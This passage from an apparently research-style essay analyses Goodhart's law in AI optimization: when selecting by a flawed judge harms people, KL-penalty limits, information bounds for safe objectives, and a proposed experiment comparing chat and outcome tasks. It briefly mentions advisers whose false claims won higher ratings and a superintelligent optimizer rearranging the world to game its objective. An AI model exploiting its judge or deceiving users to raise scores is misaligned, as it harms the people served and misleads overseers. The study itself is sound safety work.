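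Errors that are independent of a plan's quality, even heavy-tailed ones, can make optimization ineffective but not harmful on average, because a better plan is always at least as likely to be selected as a worse one. For selection to leave people worse off on average than choosing plans at random, the judge has to overrate bad plans more than good ones.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. Suppose true value and error are jointly normal with mean zero, variances a and b, and covariance c. Among options that score above a high threshold m, the average true value is then approximately

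$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c} \times m$$

They assume that true value varies more than the error does (a > b), which keeps the fraction positive, so selection keeps helping. Without that assumption, the fraction can be negative. For example, it is −0.25 when a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5. Each extra point of score then lowers true value by a quarter of a point from the start, even though every distribution has light tails. The shopping advisers may have been a similar case, because a false claim raised the rating most when the product was unsuitable.

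El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which a measure correlates well with the goal and yet maximizing it is unboundedly bad. It rests on these assumptions:

- True value is at most 0 and has no lower limit, but worse outcomes are exponentially rarer.
- At every level of true value, the judge's errors average zero and have the same variance, ε². The correlation between score and value is then 1/√(1 + ε²), or 0.995 if ε is 0.1.
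- The errors follow power laws, with slightly heavier tails for worse outcomes. The density of an error of size x falls as x⁻⁵ for the best outcomes, and the exponent approaches −4 for the worst.

As selection gets stronger, more of the highest scores go to the worst outcomes, because their errors have the heaviest tails, and the average true value of the selected outcomes falls without limit. Checking the judge's average error and variance at each level of welfare would not reveal the problem.

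The average true value falls extremely slowly, though. The tail exponents imply that it is very roughly −√(K/3) after K nats. Reaching −10, nine standard deviations below the unselected average of −1, would take more than 300 nats, and best-of-n rarely exceeds 10. So the theorem shows that correlation doesn't guarantee against disaster under unlimited optimization, but it doesn't predict disaster under ordinary selection.

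In their simulation of a recommender system, the measure fails much sooner. A simulated user enjoys content close to their current taste, and what they consume gradually shifts that taste. The measure has the user's original taste right but underestimates the shift. Across random settings of the recommender, its correlation with the user's real satisfaction was 0.8. Out of 100,000 settings, about 10.5 nats of selection, the setting the measure rated highest gave a real satisfaction of 986, while the best available gave 56,539. The researchers don't regard such a simple model as compelling evidence. But in the simulation, as in most town plans and unlike in most chat experiments, the selected option changes the people it is meant to serve.

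### How far a search over outcomes can go

Best-of-n can't make any text more than n times as likely as under the base policy. If one in a billion plans from the base policy describes a town without human contact, best-of-1,000 selects such a plan at most once in a million times. This cap probably helps explain why chat curves turn down so gently. An evolutionary search over outcomes has no such cap because it can build on each strange plan it finds. It can eventually reach lives unlike any that people have led, where edge instantiation becomes a practical concern.

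Divergence can be measured in reinforcement learning, but a small divergence between texts can correspond to a large change in what they describe. Suppose a base policy ends half its plans with "residents may refuse changes to their homes" and the other half with "residents may not refuse changes to their homes". A policy that always writes the second sentence has a KL divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the base policy, yet it has removed a right from everyone in the town. Kwa and colleagues cite work by Laidlaw and others, which shows that a KL penalty on actions can be ineffective and proposes penalizing changes in the resulting situations. That penalty would be better suited to outcomes, but Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty on situations also fails when errors are heavy-tailed.

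The gold standard may also fail at the extremes. On a scale from 0 to 10, a dull town might score 3 and a ruined one 0, so a curve that falls from 5 to 4.9 could mean that every plan became slightly duller or that one plan in 50 became a catastrophe. People who rate descriptions also have little experience with towns that are ruined or strange in some new way.

### How much a safe judge would have to know

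Marklund and colleagues give a formal argument that large outcome spaces are dangerous. They study objectives that score only outcomes, as a judge of finished towns does, and an agent that knows its environment and picks whatever maximizes its objective. They compare an untrained robot, which moves at random, falls over and does no harm, with a superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary function of its camera images and might rearrange the world to produce images that score highly. They call a result catastrophic if its value is below a threshold set between these two cases.

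Their main theorem gives the least information about people's true preferences that an objective must contain to stay above that threshold:

$$\text{information} \ge \frac{1}{p} \times D$$

Here D depends on how far the safety threshold is above the value of optimizing something arbitrary. The attainability, p, is a capable agent's best chance of bringing about any one named outcome, averaged over the environments it might face.

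The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. Suppose outcomes fall at random into a million groups, and only one group is attainable. The agent will choose the highest-scoring outcome in that group. To make that choice safe whichever group is attainable, the objective has to contain information about a safe outcome in nearly all of the groups.

In an invented example, true value runs from −1 to 1, the safety threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective has a value of 0.01, which makes D 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, and therefore at least 2.3 million yes-or-no comparisons, since each carries at most one bit.

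The theorem's weak point is its assumption that true values are independent, which means that learning about one outcome gives no information about a similar one. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which all outcomes within a known group have the same value, and p becomes the chance of reaching the group. They argue that p would stay tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. This seems doubtful for town plans. Any exact future of a town is nearly impossible to bring about on purpose, but "a quiet town with a clinic, where residents control their own homes" is possible in many districts. If p for that group were one half, the bound would drop to about 5 bits. How worrying the theorem is therefore depends on how well a judge generalizes, which experiments can measure.

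The same researchers prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information a designer can provide about true preferences, there is some objective that, optimized by a limited amount, does better than acting without knowledge. Together with the main theorem, this predicts a curve that first rises and eventually falls, but it doesn't give a formula for the curve or locate its peak.

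In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the peak in advance, because nobody can write the true goal as a formula and so nobody can know the tail of the error. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization. Their argument is strong against setting a limit from chat data alone. It is weaker against forecasting scores on a stated gold standard, since Gao and colleagues predicted gold scores out to 60,000 samples from data that stopped at 1,000. Such a forecast still can't predict harm that the gold standard doesn't measure.

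### A matched transfer test

An experimenter could test transfer directly by applying the same judge, gold standard and optimizer to a chat task and an outcome task, then checking how well the curve fitted on the chat task predicts the curve on the outcome task. Both tasks could use the lists of comfort, autonomy and company from the outcome experiment.

In the chat task, four people who share a building ask how to divide its space and chores, and the model recommends an arrangement. In the outcome task, the model describes the four people's lives under an arrangement. Each arrangement corresponds to a fixed list of twelve numbers, which the gold formula scores in both tasks. The texts should be about equally long in both tasks, and the base policy should produce the same mix of lists, because otherwise a difference in the spread of gold scores could be mistaken for a difference in the curves.

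A further outcome task would use a much wider range of lists, including some that describe lives with no autonomy or no company. If the curve changes between advice and ordinary outcomes, the cause is the kind of text. The cause is the range of outcomes if the curve changes only in the wide-range task, as we would expect from the arguments about tails.

The optimizer has to be the same for both tasks because it also affects the curve. In Wahi's toy example with a proxy that overrates rare outputs, true reward rose and then fell under best-of-n and under a more flexible optimizer, but it ended well above its starting point under a restricted optimizer that stood in for prompt search. An experimenter who used best-of-n for chat and prompt search for outcomes could mistake the effect of the optimizer for a difference between the tasks.

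The experimenter should record predictions in advance for the safe level, the formula and the shape of the curve. For the safe level, they use only the chat curve to predict where outcome scores peak. For the formula, they fit α and β to outcome scores at n = 4, 16 and 64, then predict the scores at 256 and 1,024. They fit rival formulas, including one that levels off, to the same data. For the shape, they test whether outcome scores clearly rise and then fall by more than the smallest drop that matters.

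The initial slope, α, should be easier to predict than the other coefficient, β, which depends on texts too rare to appear in a sample of unselected texts. For normally distributed scores, α is proportional to the within-prompt correlation between judge and gold standard, and such a sample is enough to estimate that correlation. If it is 0.60 for chat and 0.54 for outcomes, α should be about 10% lower for outcomes.

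Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chat curve has α = 1 and β = 0.2, and the outcome curve has α = 0.9 and β = 0.4. Both curves follow the same formula, but the chat curve peaks at 6.25 nats and the outcome curve peaks at 1.3 nats, which takes about nine samples. A council that optimized up to the chat peak would get a gold gain of −0.25, leaving residents worse off than with an unselected plan.

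One judge yields only one pair of peaks. With ten or more judges of different sizes and families, the experimenter could check whether judges with late chat peaks also have late outcome peaks. Even if the peaks never matched, a stable ratio between them would be useful, because a council could measure the chat peak cheaply and scale it down to estimate the outcome peak.

Average scores could still miss rare disasters. If one selected plan in 1,000 is disastrous, a test on 500 districts has about a 60% chance of containing none, and finding none shows only that the rate is probably below 0.6%. The experimenter should report the worst 1% of gold scores at each pressure as well as the average and, for the wide-range task, use a gold formula that can go far below zero.

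Even a clear success would apply only to outcomes that the lists can represent. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a model environment must contain to be informative about the argument that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would end in human extinction. They take no position on whether the argument is right. Two of their conditions are that concepts such as "happy" can't be basic elements of the environment and that an agent must be able to change or dismantle almost anything in it.

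The lists meet neither condition. Autonomy is a number from the start, and the search can only move points between residents and goods, so it can't find a state of affairs that the judge mistakes for autonomy. A richer simulation could allow that, but then someone would have to work out from the simulated events how well off each person was, so the gold score would no longer be exact.
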